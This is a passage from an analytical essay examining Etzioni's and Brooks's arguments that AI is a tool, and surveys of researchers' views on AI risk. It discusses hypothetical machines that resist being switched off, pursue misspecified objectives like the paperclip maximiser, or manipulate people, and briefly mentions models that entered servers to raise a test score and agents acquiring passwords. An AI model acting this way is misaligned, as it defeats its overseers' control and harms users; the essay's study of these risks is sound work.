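Etzioni's remedy was mostly legal. In September 2017, after Musk had urged the governors of the American states to regulate AI, he published an article in the New York Times, which a Kansas newspaper reprinted as The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He thought Asimov's laws elegant but ambiguous, and proposed three of his own:

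1. An AI system must be subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator.
2. It must clearly disclose that it is not human.
3. It cannot retain or disclose confidential information without explicit approval from the source.

Under the first rule, "My A.I. did it" would not excuse illegal behaviour. Etzioni wanted judges or legislators to change the common law so that nobody could claim in defence that a system had done something its owner could not understand or anticipate. In 2018 he wrote that the fault lies with the owner, operator or builder, depending on the case, and that existing law determines which. He also added guidelines against AI weapons and against systems that increase existing bias. He wanted governments to regulate applications such as cars and toys but not research, since he expected China to overtake any country that slowed down.

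These rules treat AI as software whose owner is responsible for it, as a carmaker is responsible for an exploding airbag. They follow from the argument that AI is a tool. If the machine has no aims, the only aims involved belong to people, and existing law already covers people. The first rule also gives builders a reason to look for omissions before a court finds them.

But nobody needs such a rule for a calculator, because its owner can anticipate everything it does. The rule is also weakest where the specification is at fault. In Stanford HAI's interview *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni said of accidents with partly self-driving cars that the driver is at fault for misusing the car, and the manufacturer may be at fault if the technology does not work as specified. If a careful driver uses a car that correctly follows a bad specification, neither is clearly to blame, although a court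 might well call the design defective. Damages also come only after the harm, so they can work for car crashes but not for a disaster that leaves no one to sue.

Etzioni also wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch. At Stevens he illustrated this with HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He didn't explain how a switch could be impregnable to a system that can foresee someone pressing it, which is the problem raised in the fourth step of Bostrom's argument.

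He came closest to that difficulty in work with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. In 2016 they proposed "AI guardians", programs that oversee other programs and keep them within the law and ethical norms (University of Washington, *UW CSE's Oren Etzioni*, 2016). They developed the idea in 2017 in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They wrote that machines, however smart, "have no goals or motivations of their own", and that it was hard to see why driverless cars would unite to march on Washington. Later in the article, they warned that driverless cars, which learn from experience, may notice other cars breaking the speed limit and may "decide to speed as well". Nobody gave the car that aim or wrote it into the code. This is the third kind of fault, which also appeared in the route planner that learned to favour the ring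 road.

The Etzionis thought that human supervisors could not do the job of the guardian programs, because learned systems are opaque and a person is too slow to stop a weapon when a child runs into the target area. Wiener had said much the same in 1960. The Etzionis admitted that they knew of no perfect system, since the guardians also need oversight. They gave people the final authority to shut down both the operating program and its guardian.

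### The canaries

By 2020 Etzioni was tired of arguing about dates, and he proposed a test. His article for MIT Technology Review, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, appears in full in *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critic's paragraph-by-paragraph reply. Etzioni named four "canaries", early signs that human-level AI was approaching:

- a program that formulates its own learning problems
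- a car that drives itself as well as a person does
- an AI doctor able to interview patients and handle complications
- a system that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni gives his best version of the tool argument in the canary about learning problems. He wrote that "machine learning" is a misnomer, just as it would be wrong to say baby penguins know how to fish. The parents catch the fish, digest it and put morsels into the babies' mouths. People likewise pick the problem, collect the examples and label them, and the machine does only the "last mile", which is finding statistical patterns. In the Stanford interview he said people also supply the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. On this view, AlphaGo's victory was an achievement of the people at DeepMind.

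This argument is better than the calculator comparison because Etzioni describes how engineers build the systems and says what would change his mind. He found it reassuring that people write the loss function, but a loss function is an objective, and people can write it badly, which is where the specification problem begins. He had shown that machines were not inventing their own purposes, but not that people had given them the right ones.

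He also expected "ample time" after a canary fell to design robust off switches and settle which red lines AI must not cross. His critic pointed out that the same canaries were supposed to mean that human-level AI was near, and that the preparation might take many years. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, observed that if the gap is short, Etzioni's reasoning implies that people should worry much sooner. Etzioni had compared preparing for very unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to act as if God exists. The critic replied that human-level AI arriving soon was much likelier than a house fire, which people insure against.

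In October 2020 Etzioni said that the canaries had not yet fallen, and that GPT-3, a large language model, could not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. The conversation canary has since fallen. He had chosen it after the voice assistant Alexa failed to work out whether "it" meant his trophy or his carry-on bag. Current chatbots handle such questions easily. Language models also weaken the penguin comparison a little. They learn largely by predicting the next word of a text, so people don't have to write the labels, though they still choose the objective.

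### Agents and the calculator

Etzioni has since become impatient for AI to do more by itself. GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, published around an event in March 2026, recounts how he grew so frustrated following ChatGPT's step-by-step instructions that he asked it, "Do you work for me, or do I work for you?" It answered that it could not do the work for him. He thinks closing the gap between AI that talks and AI that acts defines the current moment in AI.

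An AI agent closes the gap between intelligence and autonomy by taking an instruction, planning steps, carrying them out with software tools, and checking the results, repeating this until the task is done. Unlike a calculator's user, who chooses every operation, an agent's user gives only the goal, so on a long task the agent has to find subgoals the user never mentioned, such as getting a password or finding more disk space. Etzioni's 1994 softbot did this in a small way when it added a step to copy a file to tape. When he compared AI to a calculator, he was therefore describing a simpler kind of AI than one he had worked on himself.

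The tool argument is partly right, because agents still mostly get their final aims from people. Even the OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's servers were trying to get a better score on a test that people had set them. But the argument wrongly concludes that a system with no aims of its own cannot turn against anyone.

In Etzioni's table, a capable agent with an open-ended task and its owner's passwords belongs in the box for high intelligence and high autonomy. In 2017 his only example for that box was his son. Owners give an agent this autonomy by granting it permissions, which is a reason to make them liable. Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper is therefore more useful than Etzioni's 2014 essay to an owner who leaves an agent running overnight and must decide beforehand what it may delete and when it should refuse. The owner's problem is harder than the one in the 1994 paper, because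 an agent on the internet has incomplete information and is never the only thing changing its environment.

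## Brooks's two essays: "a tool, not a threat" and the "seven deadly sins"

Etzioni thought a machine could be highly intelligent without having goals of its own. Rodney Brooks, who had spent his career making robots, agreed that AI was a tool, but he also doubted that anyone would build a machine that intelligent for centuries. He based his two essays on the subject, from 2014 and 2017, largely on how little machines understood.

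### The Roomba that did not know people exist

Brooks wrote the earlier essay for his company, Rethink Robotics, and Robohub republished it in November 2014. Responding to fears of malevolent AI, he argued that a machine could be evil towards people only if it intended to do something and understood human goals, motives and behaviour. Deep learning, the method behind most of the progress then in the news, provides neither intention nor understanding. It trains a many-layered network on examples until the network can sort new ones. Brooks wrote that such a network can pick out pictures of cats without knowing what a cat is, or that cats are much more like dogs than like salamanders. The network cannot explain how it recognised the cat or work out what would follow if it were wrong.

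His main example was the Roomba, the vacuum cleaner from his previous company, which he thought might have more volition than any other robot in the world. It comes out on a schedule, steers around furniture that somebody has moved, and avoids falling down stairs. When a sensor picks up the sound of dirt rattling through the suction system, the Roomba circles the spot until the noise drops below a set level. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, because it has no concept of people, of houses, or of its "real mission" to clean houses for somebody. Rethink's factory robot Baxter was slightly more advanced in this respect. It stopped and backed off when it bumped into someone, though it did not connect the person in its way with the person who had trained it.

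These examples are good evidence that robots aren't malicious, but weaker evidence that machines that don't understand what they are doing are safe. A Roomba uses the rattling noise as a proxy for dirt, so it would treat spilled beads as an especially dirty patch. That mistake does little harm because a Roomba is a small vacuum cleaner. Baxter moved its arms near people, so its designers made it stop on contact, even though they didn't suspect it of malice.

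Brooks expected the missing abilities to come slowly. To succeed, a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools better than human ones, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He noted that people had flown winged machines for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, and that the engineers did it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling, not by adding computing power. He thought each of the abilities a malevolent AI needed was much harder to achieve than that, and that such a machine would take "most likely, centuries". With spectacular luck, he thought, AI might have the intentions of a lizard in thirty years.

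Yet in the same essay he cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI. They found that experts' predictions did not differ from non-experts', and that the predictions strongly tended to put it 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing. If so, "centuries" was a guess too, and the study gives no reason to trust an expert's guess more than anyone else's.

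Brooks had also answered a weaker argument than the one Russell made. In the 2014 statement that FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, reproduced on its website, Russell said that the primary concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions. In a set of slides, he listed as misconceptions both "spontaneous malevolence" and the idea that a dangerous machine would need armies of robots. He noted that people affect the world with words, so an internet connection would be more than enough. This directly answers Brooks's claim that such a machine would need dexterous hands or tools.

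Brooks has been more right about robots than about software. In 2014 he wrote that nobody was really trying to connect broad knowledge, like that in IBM's Watson, to a Roomba or a Baxter, because it was enormously difficult. People are trying now, but in November 2026 Robohub reported that the new AI100 study still lists embodied AI (AI that senses and acts through a physical body) among the open grand challenges.

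### Four kinds of prediction

Brooks later asked more broadly why predictions about the future of AI are so often wrong. He had sketched part of an answer for the website Edge, which in 2015 collected nearly 200 short essays on machines that think. In the excerpt in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), he compared the fear of runaway AI to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that warp drives were just around the corner.

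He gave the full answer in Brooks (2017), a long essay posted on his own website that September. Etzioni's article on regulation had just appeared in the New York Times, and Brooks praised it for arguing against hysteria. He was also angry about a MarketWatch graphic, which implied that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 in 10 to 20 years. By his estimate, no robots were doing such work at the time.

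He sorted the predictions he disliked into four classes:

- **A. Artificial general intelligence (AGI).** People will build autonomous agents that operate in the world much as living beings do. Brooks had always wanted to do this himself and thought it possible in principle, but he believed it was very far off and wondered whether people were smart enough to manage it.
- **B. The Singularity.** An AI will become better than people at AI research and then improve itself without end, which is Good's intelligence explosion with ever faster computers added. Brooks compared belief in this to a religion. For those who hoped to get there by simulating brains, he pointed out that researchers had known the full wiring of a worm with 302 neurons for about thirty years and were not yet halfway to simulating it.
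- **C. Misaligned values.** Machines will become superhuman at getting things done but will not share human values.
- **D. Hostile AI.** Machines will take an active dislike to people and decide to destroy them. Brooks thought this was "even wronger" than misaligned values and blamed Hollywood for its popularity.

In 2014 Brooks argued only against the idea of hostile AI. His "seven deadly sins" essay treated misaligned values as a separate category, and so challenged the claim that Bostrom and Russell were actually making.

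### The case against misaligned values

Brooks began by conceding that there could be true versions of this prediction. His example was someone who buys an airline ticket to a city and then sees web pages fill up with advertisements for tickets to the same city. He blamed "poorly designed evaluation functions" in the programs that place the advertisements. An evaluation function scores the things a program might do, so Brooks was describing the specification problem in different terms.

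Brooks added that such a silly result was no sign of super-capable intelligence. That is true, but nobody had said that bad objectives were a sign of intelligence. Russell was worried about a very capable system with a bad objective, and a cleverer advertising program scored on clicks would get more clicks.

Brooks then quoted an unnamed author on the paperclip machine, whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine may invent incredible technologies while it turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, the author wrote, "but its decisions are still just plain dumb". Brooks withheld the name "as an act of generosity". The author was Stuart Russell, and the sentence is from his contribution to the 2015 Edge collection, a piece MIRI lists as *Will They Make Us Better People?* It comes just before the passage that MIRI reprints, in which Russell complained that AI researchers treat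 the objective as somebody else's responsibility. They say that the decisions are great and only the utility function is wrong, which is not the AI system's fault. Russell asked why it isn't, since people would certainly blame him if he behaved that way.

Russell used "dumb" to mean dumb in the eyes of an ordinary person. His machine is extremely good at choosing actions that lead to more paperclips.

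Brooks replied that no such program could exist in any version of the real world. He thought it impossible for a program to be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Borrowing Russell's phrase, he called it "just plain dumb" to think that technology might evolve this way. He gave no argument for this in the essay. In the comments, a reader objected that the facts about how to reach a goal need not overlap with the facts about how to keep people alive and happy, and that Brooks needed to defend his claim. An unsigned reply, evidently from Brooks, said that to take everything away from human society, the machine would have to trick people into giving it things they would not naturally give up, so it would have to understand what people want and need. The reader accepted that but answered that the machine would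 still have no reason to care, and the exchange ended there.

Brooks's point about trickery does rule out a machine that wrecks society out of ignorance, but Russell had not described an ignorant machine. A con man knows exactly what his victim wants and uses that knowledge to take his savings. To rule out the paperclip machine, Brooks needed to show that a system that understands people's wishes will also serve them, but he assumed this.

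Brooks could have made the better argument that engineers who can build a machine that understands people this well can presumably make its objective what people want instead of a count of paperclips. Dietterich and Horvitz had proposed something like this in 2015. It may work, but someone has to do it before the machine can resist correction. Trained systems have also sometimes broken instructions they could explain well.

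Brooks then argued that people take the problem seriously because researchers see an intellectually interesting question and use their "well known voices" to promote it as urgent, and hangers-on turn it into a threat to mankind. He gave no evidence for this, and even if it were true, the problem could still be real. Russell had also given a more ordinary reason to work on value alignment, his term for making a machine's objective match what people value. He wrote that robots in the home and cars that drive themselves will have to hold many of the values that people hold. Brooks, who had co-founded a company that sold domestic robots, did not respond to this point.

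A year later, in August 2018, Brooks gave a different account of who was worried. He told the economist Russ Roberts on the podcast EconTalk that none of the people who worry about AI risk had ever done any work in AI itself (transcript in Econlib 2018). He had just been talking about Bostrom, Hawking and Musk, and he may have meant only well-known outsiders like them. A listener, Robert Wiblin, took him to mean everyone and posted a list of counter-examples, including Russell, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and the machine-learning researchers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Paul Christiano. If Brooks did mean everyone, he was wrong, and he had mentioned a counter-example himself in 2017, when he complained about an author who had just been arguing for AI risk at a major AI conference in Melbourne.

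That author, Russell, wanted research into ways of proving mathematically that a system's goals match those of people. Brooks called this a "vain hope". He wrote that large teams working for years cannot prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from outside hackers, so nobody will prove very much about large AI systems. He had good reason to doubt that a theorem can cover a large system, everything around it, and everyone who might try to break it. This is a reason to expect less from proofs, but it does not make the problem smaller. Somebody who agrees with Brooks about proofs should probably worry slightly more, since one of the proposed remedies would not work. Proofs can also establish more modest results, such as the assumptions under which an agent will let people switch it off.

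Brooks ended the essay with the example of horses. He wrote that people lived with horses and used them for thousands of years without "a single theorem about horses", although horses have superhuman strength and desires of their own. Riders manage with bridles, fences, selective breeding and a lot of experience. The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that people can live safely only with agents they have proved to be safe.

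But horses are stronger than people and much worse at planning, whereas the worry about misaligned values concerns machines that plan better than people do. A horse cannot work out that its owner means to sell it and plan to prevent the sale. Living with a more intelligent species has had mixed results for horses, since people chose their work, their mates and often when they died. The comparison also fits badly with the 2014 essay's title, which calls AI a tool, because horses have aims of their own, and Brooks and Etzioni both said AI has none.

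### The seven errors

Brooks also claimed that the paperclip story depends on several of the seven errors described in the rest of his essay. He labelled each error with the types of prediction he thought it harmed most.

1. **Over- and underestimating (A, B, C, D).** People tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks took this from Roy Amara, a futurist who co-founded the Institute for the Future in Palo Alto.
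2. **Imagining magic (B, C, D).** People cannot see the limits of a technology that is far enough beyond their own, so they talk as if it had none, and nobody can prove them wrong.
3. **Performance versus competence (A, B, C).** People see a machine do one task and credit it with the general ability of a person who can do that task.
4. **Suitcase words (A, B).** Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, used this name for words with many meanings packed inside. "Learn" covers using chopsticks and getting to know a city, so people who read that a machine has learned something imagine that it learned as they would.
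5. **Exponentials (A, B).** People expect a rapid improvement to go on multiplying. Brooks wrote this label as "A,B,B,B,…" because the error does most to support the Singularity. His example was the iPod. The storage in a $400 model doubled repeatedly, from 10 gigabytes to 160 in 2007, and ten more years of that would have given 160,000 gigabytes. The growth stopped abruptly, because an iPod could already hold any reasonable person's music collection.
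6. **Hollywood scenarios (C, D).** People imagine one new machine arriving in a world that is otherwise the same as today's.
7. **Speed of deployment (B, C, D).** People expect new inventions to spread as fast as updates to a website, when machinery takes decades.

Brooks applies the label for misaligned values to five of the seven sins, all except suitcase words and exponentials. Those five vary widely in how relevant they are to misaligned values.

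Amara's law mostly bears on when to worry about AI. Brooks illustrated it with the Global Positioning System. The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to help it place bombs precisely, nearly cancelled the programme repeatedly, and first used it in war in 1991. GPS now keeps the electrical grid synchronised and helps determine which seeds go into which part of a field. Brooks thought that people were overestimating AI in 2017 and were most likely underestimating it in the long term. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to worry less about misaligned machines next year and more about those in 2050. One reader noted that a slow start followed by growth beyond all predictions looks a lot like the exponential curve Brooks attacks later in the essay.

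To explain the error about magic, Brooks imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would watch it play films, do sums and display his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Unable to explain it, he would not know its limits and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thought people who fear AI are in the same position. He told Roberts that he could not have arguments with Bostrom or the writer Sam Harris because they always resorted to saying the machine would be more powerful than he could imagine.

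Brooks's complaint is fair when an argument assumes a machine with unlimited power, but the case for worrying about misaligned values requires only a machine that plans better than the people who want to correct it. Newton could also underestimate the phone, and Brooks himself asked whether Newton would ever guess that it could connect him to people anywhere in the world. Someone who cannot see the limits of a technology has reason to be uncertain about them, but not to think they are low. In the comments, Brooks went further and wrote that there was no evidence at all that superintelligent machines are possible. Yet in another reply he observed that people are machines made of biomolecules, so in principle somebody might build machines as intelligent as people. It would be odd if human intelligence were the maximum.

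Brooks illustrated the difference between performance and competence with a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. If a person describes the picture correctly, we assume that they also know what shape a Frisbee is and that people don't eat them. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could produce the same caption but could not answer questions about either fact. Brooks concluded that people go badly wrong when they judge a program's abilities the way they can judge a person's.

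This is the most useful of the seven errors, and it counts against Brooks's own reply to Russell. There he assumed that a machine able to manipulate people would also have the traits that usually accompany that skill in a person, including some reluctance to ruin everybody. The Frisbee example is a warning not to expect a machine with the skill to have those traits as well.

Brooks's Hollywood examples put advanced robots in an otherwise unchanged world. In *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper, and in *Blade Runner* a detective calls an almost human robot from a pay phone. Brooks thought AI pessimists show the same lack of imagination. Before any evil superintelligence appears, he wrote, there will be belligerent but somewhat less intelligent machines, and before those, grumpy, annoying and arrogant ones. He argued that people will change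 the machines and the world along the way, so nothing will come as a shock.

This is the best reason in either essay to expect that people will cope. But every machine in the sequence is visibly hostile, so the argument applies much better to hostile AI than to AI with misaligned values. A system with a slightly wrong objective can seem fine for years, because its objective and its owner's wishes usually lead to the same actions. People will learn something useful from the early machines only if the fault shows while it is still easy to fix. Brooks told Roberts, "We won't let it go that way." Like Horvitz's reassurance in 2015, this depends on people taking precautions, and research on value alignment is one of them.

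Brooks knew most about deployment because he had visited factories for years. The US Air Force still flew B-52 bombers from the early 1960s, and he regularly saw factory computers running Windows 3.0, which came out in 1990. Most factories run on programmable logic controllers, which date from 1968 and still imitate the electrical relays they replaced. Consultants and electricians need weeks to change what a controller does. One of the main manufacturers of these controllers told him it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. He therefore called the idea of a paperclip machine that commandeers the world's resources a "nutty fantasy". In the interview with Roberts, Brooks recalled a tweet in which Musk took the blame for overestimating how easy it would be to automate a whole factory.

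All this is strong evidence against a sudden takeover of the physical economy, but it is much less relevant to systems that work through software. Brooks himself contrasted the two, writing that Facebook could release new features almost hourly because the cost of deploying more code is close to zero. Chatbots and AI agents spread in the same way.

### The magazine version

In October 2017 MIT Technology Review published a shorter version of the essay, and Roberts based his interview on it. This version keeps all seven errors but omits the four classes and their labels, as well as the remarks on paperclips, proof and horses. Near the beginning, Brooks lists things that people wrongly fear, including "AI that has values different from ours and might try to destroy us".

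On his own website, Brooks had presented hostile machines and misaligned machines as two predictions and had said that one was more wrong than the other. A reader of the magazine would take them for a single prediction, and might think that an argument against hostile machines also refutes the prediction about misaligned ones. The magazine version also merged them in the passage about Hollywood, replacing "predictions C and D" with predictions about AI "getting out of control and killing people". The cuts make sense for a magazine with limited space, but they removed the only part of the essay in which Brooks replied to the specification argument and left the part about malice and timing.

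The magazine did correct the iPod figures. The original had storage doubling exactly once a year from 2003 to 2007, and Brooks joked that the geneticist Gregor Mendel would have been proud of such perfect data. In the magazine the models date from 2002, 2003, 2004, 2006 and 2007, so the curve is less tidy than the one he had shown to sponsors.

### Dated claims and later views

In September 2017, to show how distant the Singularity was, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student could after one month of a first programming class. That was reasonable then but is now out of date. Language models explain, correct and write much longer programs, and professional programmers use them for this every day. Brooks could object that "understand" is a suitcase word, and that a model does not understand code the way a student does. But the models can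 pass any test a teacher would set after a month. He had offered the comparison as a measure of how far AI was from writing AI systems better than people can, and much of that distance has gone in nine years.

The Frisbee example is also out of date, since current chatbots can look at such a photograph and answer his questions about it. So is part of his discussion of suitcase words, where he said that machine learning needed a custom-made structure for each new problem and that AlphaGo could not have coped with a small change in the rules. Within months a reader sent him news of AlphaZero, a successor that had reached a superhuman level at chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go within 24 hours, starting with only the rules. Brooks answered that such systems were still not learning anything like what a person learns.

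Brooks did better on self-driving cars. He counted from 1987, when Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself along 20 kilometres of public freeway at 90 kilometres per hour, and guessed that real deployment could come four to six decades later, between 2027 and 2047. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, slightly ahead of his earliest date, but nearly all cars still have drivers.

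Brooks had not changed his mind about superintelligence by August 2018, when he spoke to Roberts. He compared people who expected it soon to people who see somebody building ladders and announce that we are getting closer to the moon. He said it might take hundreds of years, or might be beyond human ability, just as it would be immensely surprising if dolphins built a working robot dolphin. He did expect another surprise like deep learning. In Econlib's transcript, he describes deep learning as one of perhaps a hundred ideas from the 1980s that had seemed equally unpromising. He said something else would be the hottest thing in AI within a few years, and that researchers had surely written many papers about it already. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had in fact been introduced in a paper the year before.

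Brooks was also willing to let people check his forecasts. One commenter on the 2017 essay, a former physicist who had built an image classifier at home and found it frightening, predicted a tsunami of AI products within three to five years. Brooks replied that his next post would give specific dates, so that everyone could later "see who was righter". The commenter's five years ended in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Brooks published his dated predictions on 1 January 2018, promising to grade them every New Year's Day until 2050, and has posted annual scorecards since. The predictions that matter most for his disagreement with Bostrom can't be settled for a long time. He did not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, or expect to live to see one that understands that people exist in the way a six-year-old does.

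## What surveys of AI researchers showed

Brooks published his own dated predictions and promised to grade them, while Etzioni asked his colleagues for theirs. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for significant work, usually over at least ten years. He reported the answers that September in MIT Technology Review, under a headline to the effect that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

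### One question about a date

Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the Fellows only one question, which was when they thought "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) replied. Nobody chose the next 10 years. Six people (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years, and 20 (25%) chose never.

The question does not mention danger, so Etzioni inferred the claim in his headline from the answers about timing. He described anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which covered 92.5% of the replies, and reasoned that people who put superintelligence that far off did not see it as a threat.

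Stuart Russell, one of the 54, replied with the political scientist Allan Dafoe in MIT Technology Review. They wrote that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether AI was dangerous, and that a risk can be real even if it is distant. Otherwise, they argued, people should ignore climate change. Like Muehlhauser in 2014, they pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Etzioni had also complained that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to telling nuclear engineers not to study meltdowns because electricity might become cheap.

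They added that Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. That claim overstates his results in the other direction. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 and someone who, like Brooks, was thinking in centuries would both have chosen "more than 25 years", so the answer is weak evidence of how seriously anyone took the prospect.

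The magazine printed Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, below their article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted an apology by email. He did not withdraw the survey or his reading of it. He maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and that his article had supplied unique data. He offered as common ground the view that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not answer the complaint that he had asked nothing about danger, and wrote only that they still differed on many details and that "time will tell".

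Etzioni's figures were a useful correction for anyone who had got the impression from newspapers that superintelligence was imminent, but they did not refute Bostrom, who had not claimed that it was.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran the polls Etzioni was attacking. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the short questionnaire they sent in 2012 and 2013 to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 (31%) replied, including only 29 of the 100 most cited authors. In the invitation, Müller and Bostrom urged people to answer "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile,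 and explained that the results would go into *Superintelligence*. Disclosing this was honest, but it let people decide whether to reply based on what they thought of Bostrom.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, and expected superintelligence within 30 years after that. Respondents put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome for humanity at about one in three. Dafoe and Russell report that more than half of the most cited authors surveyed gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or catastrophic outcome. That group had 29 respondents, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people.

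Dafoe and Russell argued that the two surveys agree. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach a 50 percent chance of human-level AI, so most people in the same field would expect superintelligence to take that long too. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, said its own detailed comparison had also found the results similar. The surveys did agree on timing, but they could not be compared on danger because only Müller and Bostrom had asked about it.

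But Müller and Bostrom's one-in-three figure is a poor guide to what the whole field thought. The blog Slate Star Codex remarked that they had oversampled people at "weird futurist conferences", and people who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence probably take the subject more seriously than most of their colleagues.

### The question that quoted Russell

A better sample already existed when Etzioni's article came out, though its full results were unpublished. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to all 1,634 researchers they could contact who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 (21%) replied. Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI and has repeated the survey three times since. Her team kept the survey to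 12 minutes, left its subject out of the invitation, and showed each person a random selection of the questions.

One of those questions was directly about the specification problem. Respondents read a summary of Russell's 2014 statement, in which he argued that a system's objective may leave out human values and that a capable system would have reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.

Russell argued that when a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. The phone's route planner has an objective that depends only on travel time, so the traffic past the school is among the variables left out. Russell compared the result to the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

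Respondents then answered the question "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?" The table compares the 2016 shares, which Slate Star Codex reproduced, with those from October 2023, when 1,322 people answered the same question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

| Answer | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No, not a real problem | 11% | 5% |
| No, not an important problem | 19% | 9% |
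| Yes, a moderately important problem | 31% | 32% |
| Yes, a very important problem | 34% | 41% |
| Yes, among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 13% |

The share who thought the problem at least moderately important rose from 70% to 86%. Some of the rise may come from a change in the sample, because in 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. It received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

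In 2023, 57% of respondents thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 13% thought it was easier. They split evenly on whether to work on it now, with 31% rating this work more valuable than work on other problems, 30% less valuable, and the rest about equally valuable. In all, 70% thought it at least as valuable, up from about a third in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

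These answers are hard to interpret because the four engineers would have judged the two claims in Russell's summary differently. Dietterich and Horvitz had made the claim about omitted values, using the same example of the sorcerer's apprentice, and Brooks had conceded a mild version of it in his example of the airline advertisements. The tool argument and the case for worry conflict on the claim about staying switched on. A researcher who was thinking only of badly targeted advertisements could tick "a very important problem" and still believe that no machine will ever resist being switched off. Respondents also read only one side of the dispute, written by a co-author of the field's main textbook.

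In 2016 AI Impacts also asked 118 people how much public worry about AI came from misunderstandings of the research, and 74 of them described the misunderstandings. Thirteen said that people underestimate how far away general AI is at the present rate, and ten that people overestimate what current systems can do. Brooks made both complaints. Only four said that people equate intelligence with something else, the category closest to Etzioni's complaint about autonomy, and only five that people wrongly expect AI to go outside its programming. The group is small, but researchers seem to have thought of the argument about timing much more readily than the argument that machines have no aims of their own.

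Respondents' views on the intelligence explosion were fairly close to Dietterich's. In 2016 the median researcher gave machines a 10% chance of becoming vastly better than people at all professions within two years of matching them at every task, and a 50% chance within thirty years. In 2023 the figures were 10% and 60%.

### Dietterich declines to answer

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, including Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not every researcher takes for granted. He thought almost any result from such questions could support an alarming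 conclusion. He was responding to headlines that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median answer to a question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

The survey itself contains some evidence for his complaint. AI Impacts divided the extinction question into three versions and gave each respondent one at random. People who read about "future AI advances" causing the disaster gave a median probability of 5%. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%. People who read about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it gave 10%. But losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause the disaster, so it cannot be the more probable of the two. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine and doubled the median answer.

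Another critic, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Naming a mechanism would be better practice, but it might well raise the estimates.

Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the mention of extinction. She also checked whether worried people had responded in disproportionate numbers. About a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about the subject little or hardly at all, the median estimate was still 5%.

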